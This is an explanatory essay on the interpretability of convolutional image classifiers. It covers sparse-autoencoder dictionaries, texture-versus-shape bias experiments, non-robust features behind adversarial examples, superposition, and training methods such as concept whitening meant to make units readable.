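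A TopK SAE can separate features by the angle between them, so it can handle some cases that a ReLU SAE cannot. But it allows the same number of active directions for a patch of blank sky as for a patch of a crowded market, which works poorly if some features need more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues found in experiments that SAEs failed to recover features that did not fit the assumptions built into their designs, and that a new design that addressed both problems recovered some features the others had missed. They conclude that different SAEs are not interchangeable.

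Curve orientation is a difficult case because it is circular. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a dictionary to represent a curved set of activations. One is a fixed group of directions whose combinations contain the whole set, and the other is a series of landmarks along it. A circle lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions and their opposites can describe every orientation. A dozen landmarks around the circle would also cover it.

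The number of curve detectors may therefore reflect the dictionary more than the network. GoogLeNet's units detect curves at some orientations, Gorton's SAE features detect them at more, and a larger dictionary might add others. The layer could already have represented the missing orientations through the joint activity of several units.

### What happens when a direction changes

An intervention, unlike these tests, shows whether the rest of the network uses a direction. CRAFT measures each direction's importance by multiplying the directions' strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, reconstructing the activations and calculating how much that direction contributes to the variation in the output. Fel and colleagues removed directions in order of importance. Across more than 100,000 images, the class score fell faster than when they ranked the same directions by an older measure.

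The network's output thus depends on CRAFT's directions, but it might depend just as much on other directions, since almost any change to a layer that the class scores depend on will do some damage. A better test is whether changing a direction affects only one feature.

In the dog-and-car layer, for example, dog at strength 3 and car at strength 1 give the units values of 4 and 2 before the ReLU. Setting the first unit to zero leaves (0, 2), which corresponds to dog at 1 and car at −1, so both features change. Removing the dog direction instead leaves (1, −1), which corresponds to dog at 0 and car still at 1.

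Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, ran a test of this kind on a small network they had trained to report two features. Shifting the activations along one feature's direction could reverse all the network's answers about that feature without changing any answers about the other, unless the shift was extremely large. They could run this test because they already knew what the features were. An analyst testing an SAE direction first has to guess what should change and what should stay the same.

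### Important features with little variance

Lampinen and colleagues originally built the network to test whether features that matter equally to a task are equally prominent inside the network. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network had a separate output for each feature and learned both perfectly.

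They then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the outputs each feature predicted. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually responded more to the easy one. A method that gives each unit a single label could therefore miss the hard feature.

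The gap arises partly because the network learned the easy feature first. It narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. The hard feature can also be computed from different intermediate steps, which spread its variance over several patterns. When they trained the hard feature first and counted all these patterns, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

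In vision, the simplest feature does not always account for the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained CNNs to classify the colour, texture and shape of an object in artificial images. Colour, the easiest feature to learn, accounted for the most variance in ordinary CNNs, but shape did in ResNets, even though they also learned colour first. When each image contained three objects and the questions were different, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both kinds of network. A feature's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and the bias is hard to predict.

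This is a problem for methods that minimise reconstruction error. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two principal components with the most variance, the small network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. The network needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature.

They suggest that SAEs may have a similar bias, though they did not train any. A dictionary without the hard feature could still reconstruct about 95% of the variance. The TopK SAE on DINOv2 left 10.5% unexplained, enough to include two missing features of that size. A λ penalty makes such omissions more likely because it removes the weakest strengths first. However, an SAE with thousands of spare directions might still learn a weak feature, because representing it would slightly reduce the error.

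A partial safeguard is to put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how well the network performs. Losing the hard feature would barely affect the reconstruction error, but it would ruin half of the small network's answers. This test shows whether the reconstruction has kept the information the network needs, but not whether the dictionary has divided that information into the right features.

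### Legibility after rewriting

If a CNN is naturally interpretable only when people can read it without structure supplied by a tool, features that appear only after dictionary learning do not make it so. Like Offert and Bell, Hindupur and colleagues cite Locatello and colleagues, and they conclude that an SAE's inductive biases must match the way the network stores its features. Dictionary learning still requires such assumptions, but it moves them from the network to the tool.

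However, it does not follow that the network has, in Offert and Bell's phrase, dissolved its concepts. An SAE trained on activations starts with no information about curves or barbers, so that content must come from the network or from the photographs. A generator, by contrast, can draw a whole dog by itself. The SAE does supply the division into features, such as whether two curves count as one feature or two and how many orientations get their own direction.

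The evidence for what a layer represents is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular list of its features. Gorton's results are good evidence that GoogLeNet represents curves at orientations for which it has no unit, but not that it has a specific number of curve detectors. Drawing conclusions from what a dictionary lacks is also risky. If an auditor finds no direction for skin colour in a face classifier's dictionary, the classifier may still rely on skin colour, because the feature could be in the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

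## Whether networks rely on cues that people do not use

Even a complete list of a layer's features would not show which of them determine the network's answers, or whether people would rely on the same ones. The criticism that CNNs see in a non-human way is largely about which features they use. For years the best-known evidence for it was texture bias, which Offert and Bell took as a symptom of perceptual bias. Recent experiments have weakened that evidence. Stronger evidence is that networks learn to use patterns in photographs that people cannot see.

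### Cats with elephant skin

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate "cat", so a network's correct answer doesn't show which one it used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture indicate different categories. They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as "cat", "car" and "bottle", and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The texture for an elephant was a patch of skin. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so its texture was a photograph of many bottles. They kept only photographs that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly.

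They then combined shapes and textures by style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the style of another by matching statistics of a CNN's activations. This gave 1,280 images. In 80 of them the shape and the texture came from the same category, so the analysis left those out. Ten people saw each image for about a fifth of a second and clicked on the category they thought it showed. If *n*ₛ is the number of images that a person or network classifies by shape and *n*ₜ the number classified by texture, then

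shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

Small patches of an ImageNet photograph carry a lot of information about its class. Geirhos and colleagues tested a variant of ResNet-50 whose units each cover at most 9 × 9 pixels, far too small an area to include an object's outline. The correct class was among the variant's five highest-ranked classes for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers also made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of the dataset in which the style of a randomly chosen painting replaces each photograph's texture.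 When both networks were trained and tested on the stylized images, this top-five accuracy was only 10% for the variant and 79% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

The ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. Its architecture was unchanged, so convolution does not force a network to rely on texture. This counts against attributing texture bias to the network's built-in assumptions, as Offert and Bell's theory would.

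### What in the training produces the bias

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture and need an unusual dataset to push them towards it. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with labels that named one or the other. Their cleanest test used large letters built out of small copies of another letter, so the two cues differed only in size. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and less time to learn the large letter.

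Hermann and colleagues found that data augmentation, the practice of randomly altering training photographs to add variety, had the biggest influence. The standard recipe cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. The piece usually shows the animal's fur but not its outline. Hermann and colleagues used larger crops and added colour distortion, blur and noise, which disturb texture more than shape. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

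| Training of ResNet-50 | Images classified by shape | By texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
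| + longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network lost 5.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet. This loss is plausible because ImageNet contains many dog breeds with much the same shape, and telling them apart depends partly on their coats.

The training objective mattered less. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far a photograph had been rotated reached a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for one trained on labels. SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match altered copies of the same photograph, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's higher shape bias. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention, the operation that transformers use, made little difference (20.2%, against 23.2% for the comparable CNN).

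### Taking away one cue at a time

All these figures measure which cue a network follows when two cues conflict. A network that follows texture in such a conflict may not need texture to classify ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) centre their criticism on this distinction between preference and reliance.

They also object to the images. A texture made from many chairs still contains pieces of the chairs' outlines, as well as their colour. Style transfer also covers the background with the texture, so the image contains more texture than shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons of each category, which may have biased them towards shape.

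In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into tiles and shuffling them. Shuffling nine large tiles breaks up an object's overall shape, and shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up its parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the photograph grey. Twenty people took part, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each person or network scored on unaltered photographs.

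| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

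Shuffling leaves the texture inside each tile intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture should cope well with it. The standard ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy with 36 shuffled tiles, but 80% when the filter smoothed the texture away. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely chiefly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that this reliance may have been mistaken for texture bias. With modern training, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy with shuffled tiles. EfficientNet kept only 24%, though, so training may not be the only factor.

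By the experimenters' own measures, the filter leaves about half of the texture in place and removes about a fifth of the shape, so the 80% describes performance on images with reduced texture, not on images without texture. Shuffling creates straight seams that photographs don't contain, and a network might fail because of them. Some modern training recipes blank out patches of the training images, which may have prepared those networks for tiles in particular. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge all of this. People did far better than the CNNs in this experiment, whereas in earlier work that Hermann and colleagues cite, CNNs coped with scrambled images that people could hardly recognise. I expect the size of the tiles and the choice of photographs to matter a good deal, and a ResNet-50 had classified most of these photographs with high confidence.

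Still, the cues a CNN uses seem to follow what is informative in its training images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on different datasets. It depended more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, where texture distinguishes a field from a housing estate, and more on colour when trained on medical images.

### What the ratio hides

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original test, including with the shape-bias ratio. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets them right in 80% and 20%, although it is ten times better at using either cue. The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture. This does not undermine the finding on augmentation, because the share of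 images classified by shape more than tripled.

Many of the images are also hard to make out. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each, they correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. In one of the original control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues had told another group to ignore shape and answer by texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias. The explanation at the time was that people find it very hard to ignore shape, but perhaps the participants often could not tell what the texture was.

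The original scoring also considers only a small set of categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit", followed by "cat", and "rabbit" is not in the set, the scoring records "cat". With all 1,000 classes available, the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested got the shape right in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. With the restricted set, the averages were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the ratio gives a shape bias of 16% with all the classes and 40% with the restricted set. Correcting this flaw would therefore make CNNs look more biased towards texture.

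Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, does not put two cues in conflict. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For the former it shows white contours on black, and for the latter a mosaic of patches from inside the object. People got 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures right. A network's sensitivity to shape is

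(1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/*r*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of shape images and *r*ᵢ is the place of the correct class in the network's ranking of all classes for image *i*. Places 1, 2 and 100 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.50. Texture sensitivity works the same way, and a network's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

On this measure, the standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. That would explain why earlier studies disagreed about which cue makes a network accurate, because they used a ratio in which one cue can only gain at the expense of the other.

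Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression experiment, saying that it does not fully account for low-level texture and still depends on a ratio. When they applied it to ResNet-50s whose training should have increased reliance on shape, it did not detect the expected shift. For networks trained on images with deliberately misleading textures, for instance, REFINED-BIAS detected a move towards shape, but the suppression method did not.

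This criticism is only partly convincing. The ratio that Burgert and colleagues report compares a network with itself on unaltered photographs, and they also give the accuracy on those photographs, so it does not hide a weak network as the shape-bias ratio does. Judging a test by whether it confirms what training was meant to do also assumes that the training worked. REFINED-BIAS gives an odd result too. Putting people's scores of 99% and 87% into its preference formula gives them a shape preference of 0.53, almost the same as the ResNet-50's 0.51. The two are not strictly comparable, because people chose from a short list and their scores are not based on ranks. But a measure on which people are barely biased towards shape no longer measures which cue has more influence, which was the subject of the 2018 experiment.

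The two groups do agree that a standard ResNet-50 does not depend mainly on texture. CNNs and people still classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin very differently, but we cannot infer from this how a CNN recognises an ordinary cat.

### Using a cue and coding it

The evidence so far concerns which cues a network uses, which is a separate question from whether its representations are entangled. A CNN could have one unit that responds only to elephant skin, and classify everything with that skin as an elephant. People don't use the cue this way, but anyone who examined the unit could interpret it. Another CNN could classify by outline, as people do, but represent each outline across a hundred units that also represent other features.

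Hermann and colleagues provide some evidence that a network can represent shape even when it classifies mostly by texture. They froze two such networks, an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier to predict either the shape or the texture of the cue-conflict images from a layer's activations. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Using AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier predicted shape correctly 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%. Using ResNet-50's last convolutional block, it predicted shape correctly 66.2% of the time and texture 80.9%. Shape was harder to recover from later layers.

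These networks therefore carry plenty of information about shape but largely discard it before they answer, so a list of the features in a middle layer would be a poor guide to how such a network behaves. One can also infer little from the network's behaviour about how it encodes those features. The linear classifier could draw on every unit in the layer at once, so its success leaves open whether shape has its own units, has its own directions, or is only recoverable from a mixture, as "red" was in Olah's code for red squares and blue circles. To test whether the cues a network relies on affect how interpretable its units are, one could run Network Dissection on the ordinary ResNet-50 and on the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, and see whether individual units in the second match single concepts more closely.

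### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples suggest that networks also use cues that, unlike texture, people cannot perceive. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that it looks unchanged to people, but that a network misclassifies. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations work because they imitate real patterns in the data.

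They use "feature" more broadly than usual, for any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. Take two classes, with label *y* = 1 for cats and *y* = −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of

*y* · *f*(*x*)

is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each image, that is, if the average of

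min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)

is still positive. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

A pattern can be reliable even though people can't see it. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. In pictures of cats, each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter or darker than usual, following a fixed, random-looking pattern, and in pictures of dogs the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies by about 0.3 from picture to picture, and we assume for simplicity that these variations are independent. Nobody could see a pattern thirty times weaker than the variation around it. But a filter that adds up all the pixels, with a plus or minus sign according to the pattern, gets 100 on average for cats and −100 for dogs, with a typical variation of 0.3 × √10,000 = 30, so it is right more than 99.9% of the time. An adversary can change the average for cats from 100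 to −100 by shifting every pixel by 0.02 against the pattern.

The main experiment tests whether real photographs contain such patterns.

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class, say "cat".
2. Alter the photograph very slightly, so that an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", though to people it still shows a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set and train a new network on the result.
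5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network learned to classify ordinary photographs, which it could not have done if the alterations were meaningless quirks of the network in step 2. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it classified 87.9% correctly, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

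In a harsher version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label instead of a random one. If all dogs were labeled "cat", for example, a network could fit the training labels by learning to call anything that looks like a dog a cat, but it would then get every ordinary photograph of a dog wrong. The new network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, so it had learned the invisible patterns even though the visible ones predicted its labels just as well.

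In the random version, the alterations can slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, and a network could learn from those. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh showing that the accuracy obtainable this way is low. This effect also cannot explain the result of the harsher version, where visible features point to the wrong answer.

In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made images that a network processes alike but people see differently, which vision scientists call metamers. They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the activation vector in the layer before the classifier closely matched that of a target photograph. With an ordinary network, the resulting images tended to look more like the starting photograph than the target. A person could therefore see a lorry in an image whose activations in that layer were nearly the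 same as those for a photograph of a cat. Networks trained on these images classified ordinary photographs well but were very easy to fool.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude, much as Offert and Bell do, that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They also conclude that methods that make explanations look natural hide part of what the network uses. This is a better argument than the one from noisy feature visualisations, because the relabelling experiment shows that patterns people cannot see help classify ordinary photographs.

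The experiment shows that these patterns are enough for 63% accuracy when no other cues help, but it does not establish how much an ordinary network depends on them when it can also use ears and tails.

These cues may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that are artefacts of a dataset from small patterns that look meaningless alone but go together with something people would recognise. The fine grain of a cat's fur might be an example of the second kind, since it looks like noise in isolation.

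### Whether crowded features make networks easy to fool

Superposition offers another explanation for adversarial examples, based on how the network represents features rather than which cues it uses. If features share dimensions, an adversary can increase the measured value of one feature by making small changes to all the others that overlap with it.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows the effect. Suppose an adversary may change the five feature strengths by a total length of 1 and wants to raise the reading of feature 1 before the bias and the ReLU. Putting the whole change into feature 1 raises the reading by 1. Spreading it over all five in proportion to their overlaps raises it by

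√(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) ≈ 1.58.

If the directions have length 1, this gain is one divided by the square root of the feature's capacity, which was 0.4. A feature with its own dimension allows no gain. If 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly, the gain is √5, or about 2.2. In a deep network, the adversary can do this again at every layer.

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became easier to fool as they stored more features per dimension, but hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy models with 100 features and 20 units, making the features rarer from one model to the next. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features were stored in opposite pairs. Conversely, training the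 models to resist attacks reduced the number of features they stored.

For a real CNN, Gorton and Lewis had to use indirect evidence. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18s that others had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the more resistant networks better, which they interpret as less superposition. They also found that in the last block of an ordinary ResNet18, strongly attacked photographs activated 2.8 times as many dictionary directions as unaltered ones (351 against 126). A weaker, single-step attack barely changed the number.

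Gorton and Lewis say they can think of no way for reconstruction to improve unless superposition decreases. But a resistant network might ignore fine detail, so that its activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to reconstruct however its features are arranged. They accept that nobody can yet change superposition directly in a real network, so they cannot measure how much it contributes.

Both explanations can be true. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference also fits the relabelling result, because an attack through interference is made up of features that are useful in their own right. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that contain no useful patterns and do not fool other networks, and a new network learns nothing from them. So invisible cues cannot cause every adversarial example, and interference is one candidate for the rest. If the cause is a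 cue, a perfect dictionary would still contain entries that mean nothing to people, whereas with interference people could understand every entry and the network would still be easy to fool because the entries overlap.

### How closely networks match people

Tests designed to expose differences between CNNs and people are one-sided. Hermann and colleagues review earlier comparisons in which CNNs behaved more like people. For example, the networks favoured shape over colour, and the distance between two images' activation vectors predicted well how similar the images looked to people. But simple models inspired by biology did better than CNNs at producing distortions that people notice.

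A network can also match people well on one measure and poorly on another. Hermann and colleagues tested three CNNs from the CORnet family, which is modeled on the primate visual system. The one that scored highest on a benchmark of similarity to the brain had a shape bias of 20.3%, about the same as that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

In the suppression experiment, CLIP came closest to people, with almost the same losses for every cue. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages a network to use the properties that matter for a picture's meaning. But in Colin and colleagues' experiments, people did worse with CLIP's directions than with those of ViT-B, which had learned from ordinary labels. This suggests that relying on human-like cues does not necessarily make a network's features easier to read.

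## Whether training or design can remove the entanglement

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained only to perform a task, and their training did not reward interpretable units. Their entanglement could come from convolution itself or from how they were trained. If training is responsible, a different objective or a small design change should reduce it.

### What unlabelled images cannot settle

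Offert and Bell make the more moderate claim that units match concepts only with added supervision or further inductive biases. They rely on a theorem by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Locatello and colleagues assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate every image. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its entries. According to their theorem, no method is guaranteed to find such a representation from images alone unless its assumptions happen to suit the data.

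One can mix the factors behind a collection of images without changing the collection. Suppose that size and brightness are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. If we plot each image by its size and brightness, the points form a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation of 45 degrees. The rotated axes measure "size plus brightness" and "size minus brightness", which are also independent and follow bell curves. Either pair of factors could therefore have produced the same images with the same frequencies. A representation that separates one pair mixes the other, and we cannot determine from the images alone which pair is the true one.

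If the factors do not follow bell curves, we can map each to a standard bell curve by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. A size at the 84th percentile and a brightness at the 50th become 1 and 0. The rotation turns these into 0.71 and 0.71, so both new factors are at the 76th percentile. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on both old ones.

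Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The random seed and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled networks without labels. More disentangled networks did not need fewer examples to learn a later task.

The theorem has weaker implications for CNN classifiers than Offert and Bell's use of it suggests. It rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues accept that suitable assumptions might work for real images. A classifier also meets both of the theorem's requirements. Its labels are a form of supervision, and the ReLU is an inductive bias that treats the units' axes differently from other directions. However, the labels identify only classes, so they don't specify whether ears and fur should have separate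 units. How far ordinary training separates such features therefore has to be measured.

### The same architecture, trained differently

Zhou and colleagues used Network Dissection to compare the units of CNNs trained in different ways, and found that the training task made a large difference. Among AlexNets, the one trained to classify scenes had the most unique detectors. Those trained without labels, for example to put the pieces of an image in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. The networks trained without labels also produced worse features for classifying other images, so they may have lacked object detectors because they had learned less about objects, rather than because their representations of objects were entangled.

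Units can also detect different things after a network is retrained for a new task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their label. One of the others switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

Regularisation, which constrains a network during training, also affects the detectors it develops. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. When AlexNet was trained without dropout, it developed more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, and its accuracy on scenes fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. Batch normalisation raised accuracy but sharply reduced the number of detectors. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights developed similar numbers of detectors.

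Widening a layer seemed to help disentangle it. Zhou and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet to 768 units and found many more unique detectors, while accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, hardly increased the number of detectors. But they had also removed the fully connected layers, which may have contributed to the gain. And if every unit had the same chance of matching a concept, 768 units would match more concepts than 256 even if no unit were less entangled. The number of units also complicates their comparison of architectures, in which ResNet had the most unique detectors but VGG had the most relative to its number of units.

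These results suggest that the level of entanglement in CNNs is not fixed, since the same architecture can have many or few readable units at nearly the same accuracy. They do not establish whether having more readable units generally reduces accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to produce better features for classifying other datasets, whereas the automated comparison of 835 networks found a trade-off. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, cites conflicting results and calls the question unsettled.

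### Filters confined to one part of an object

A more direct approach is to reward readable units during training. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to make each filter in the highest convolutional layers respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. The training used no part labels.

1. Assign each filter to the category that activates it most.
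2. For each image, find the position where the filter's map peaks, and select a template centred there. The template's value at a distance of *d* steps from the peak is τ · max(1 − 4*d*/*n*, −1), where *n* is the width of the map and τ is a small constant.
3. Multiply the map by the template and set negative values to zero. In a map 16 positions wide, this deletes everything four or more steps from the peak.
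4. During training, add a loss that rewards the filter for matching a single template on images of its own category, and for matching a template of negative values, which means staying silent, on all other images.

Zhang and colleagues counted a filter as matching a labelled part in an image if the filter's active region overlapped the part with an IoU above 0.2, a stricter threshold than Network Dissection's. A filter's score is the share of images in which it matched its best-matching part. The table gives the average score and the classification accuracy on a set of six animals. In the one-animal tasks, a network only had to tell one animal from everything else.

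| Network and task | Part score, ordinary | Part score, modified | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one animal | 0.35 | 0.65 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-16, one animal | 0.50 | 0.77 | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| VGG-M, six animals | 0.50 | 0.73 | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| VGG-16, six animals | 0.72 | 0.90 | 89.7% | 91.6% |

The part scores rose in every case. Accuracy fell in the one-animal tasks, where VGG-16 made more than three times as many errors as before, but rose when the network had to distinguish six animals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters made learning easier. The modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain part of the gain.

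Some of the improvement in part scores may come from how they were measured. Zhang and colleagues scored the modified filters after step 3, which confines a filter's activity to a small region regardless of what it has learned. Applying the same step to the ordinary networks would have shown how much of the improvement came from training.

The method also defines a readable filter narrowly, as one that responds to a single part of a single category. The loss would penalise a wheel filter for responding to both cars and bicycles. Such exclusive filters would be hard to use on ImageNet, because VGG-16's last convolutional layer has only 512 filters for 1,000 classes. A follow-up, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), keeps this restriction. Zhang and colleagues planned to add filters for textures and shared parts. They left out ResNets, whose shortcuts between layers mix the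 patterns of different filters in one map.

### Axes assigned to chosen concepts

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes a module that replaces a batch normalisation layer. The designer chooses which concepts should have their own axes and supplies example images for each.

1. Whiten the layer. This means subtracting the average activation vector μ and multiplying by a matrix *W*, chosen so that all units have the same variance and no two are correlated.
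2. Rotate the result with a matrix *Q*, so that an activation vector *z* becomes *QᵀW*(*z* − μ). The data stay white whatever the rotation, so *Q* can be chosen freely.
3. After every 20 batches of ordinary training, adjust *Q* so that the images of each concept activate the concept's axis as strongly as possible on average. Keep *Q* fixed in between.

In the dog-and-car layer, for example, if dogs and cars are independent and vary equally, whitening only shifts and rescales the values, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees then gives each its own unit. Concept whitening makes some units easier to read through this rotation, although Zhou and colleagues suspected that rotation made units harder to read under batch normalisation.

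Chen and colleagues put the module into four CNNs trained on 365 kinds of scene and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet18 and from 54.7% to 54.9% in ResNet50. They then tested whether an axis ranked images of its concept above images of 79 other concepts. The axes generally did better than both the best single filter in an ordinary network and the directions that other methods had fitted to such a network.

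They also divided the similarity between activation vectors for different concepts by the similarity within a concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet18 and 0.35 with concept whitening, so the concepts became much easier to tell apart by their directions. Most of this improvement probably comes from the whitening, because the rotation that matches axes to concepts does not change the angles between vectors.

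An axis assigned to "airplane" does not necessarily detect aeroplanes. In the second layer of ResNet18, the images that most activated this axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The "person" axis responded to vertical streaks of light on a dark background. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to discover what a lower layer uses to approximate a concept, and it is useful for that, but someone who trusted the label alone would misread the layer.

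The module also leaves most of a layer's axes without an assigned concept. Chen and colleagues assigned three or seven axes at a time, and the rest can mix any other features. Concept whitening can undo a rotated code, but a rotation can't add axes, so the method cannot give every feature its own axis if the layer holds more features than units. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that forcing axes to be uncorrelated may be too strict for concepts that often appear together, such as planes and sky.

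Designers may also choose concepts for convenience. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to skin lesions, they chose the concepts "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm" because the dataset had this information.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training changes which features a network learns without naming any of them. Instead of the average loss on the training images, it minimises

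average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*),

where *L* is the loss, *x* an image, *y* its label, and δ a change whose size is at most ε. For every batch, the training program first searches for the small changes that raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The search makes training slower. It also makes imperceptible patterns a poor basis for a classification, because a small change can reverse them.

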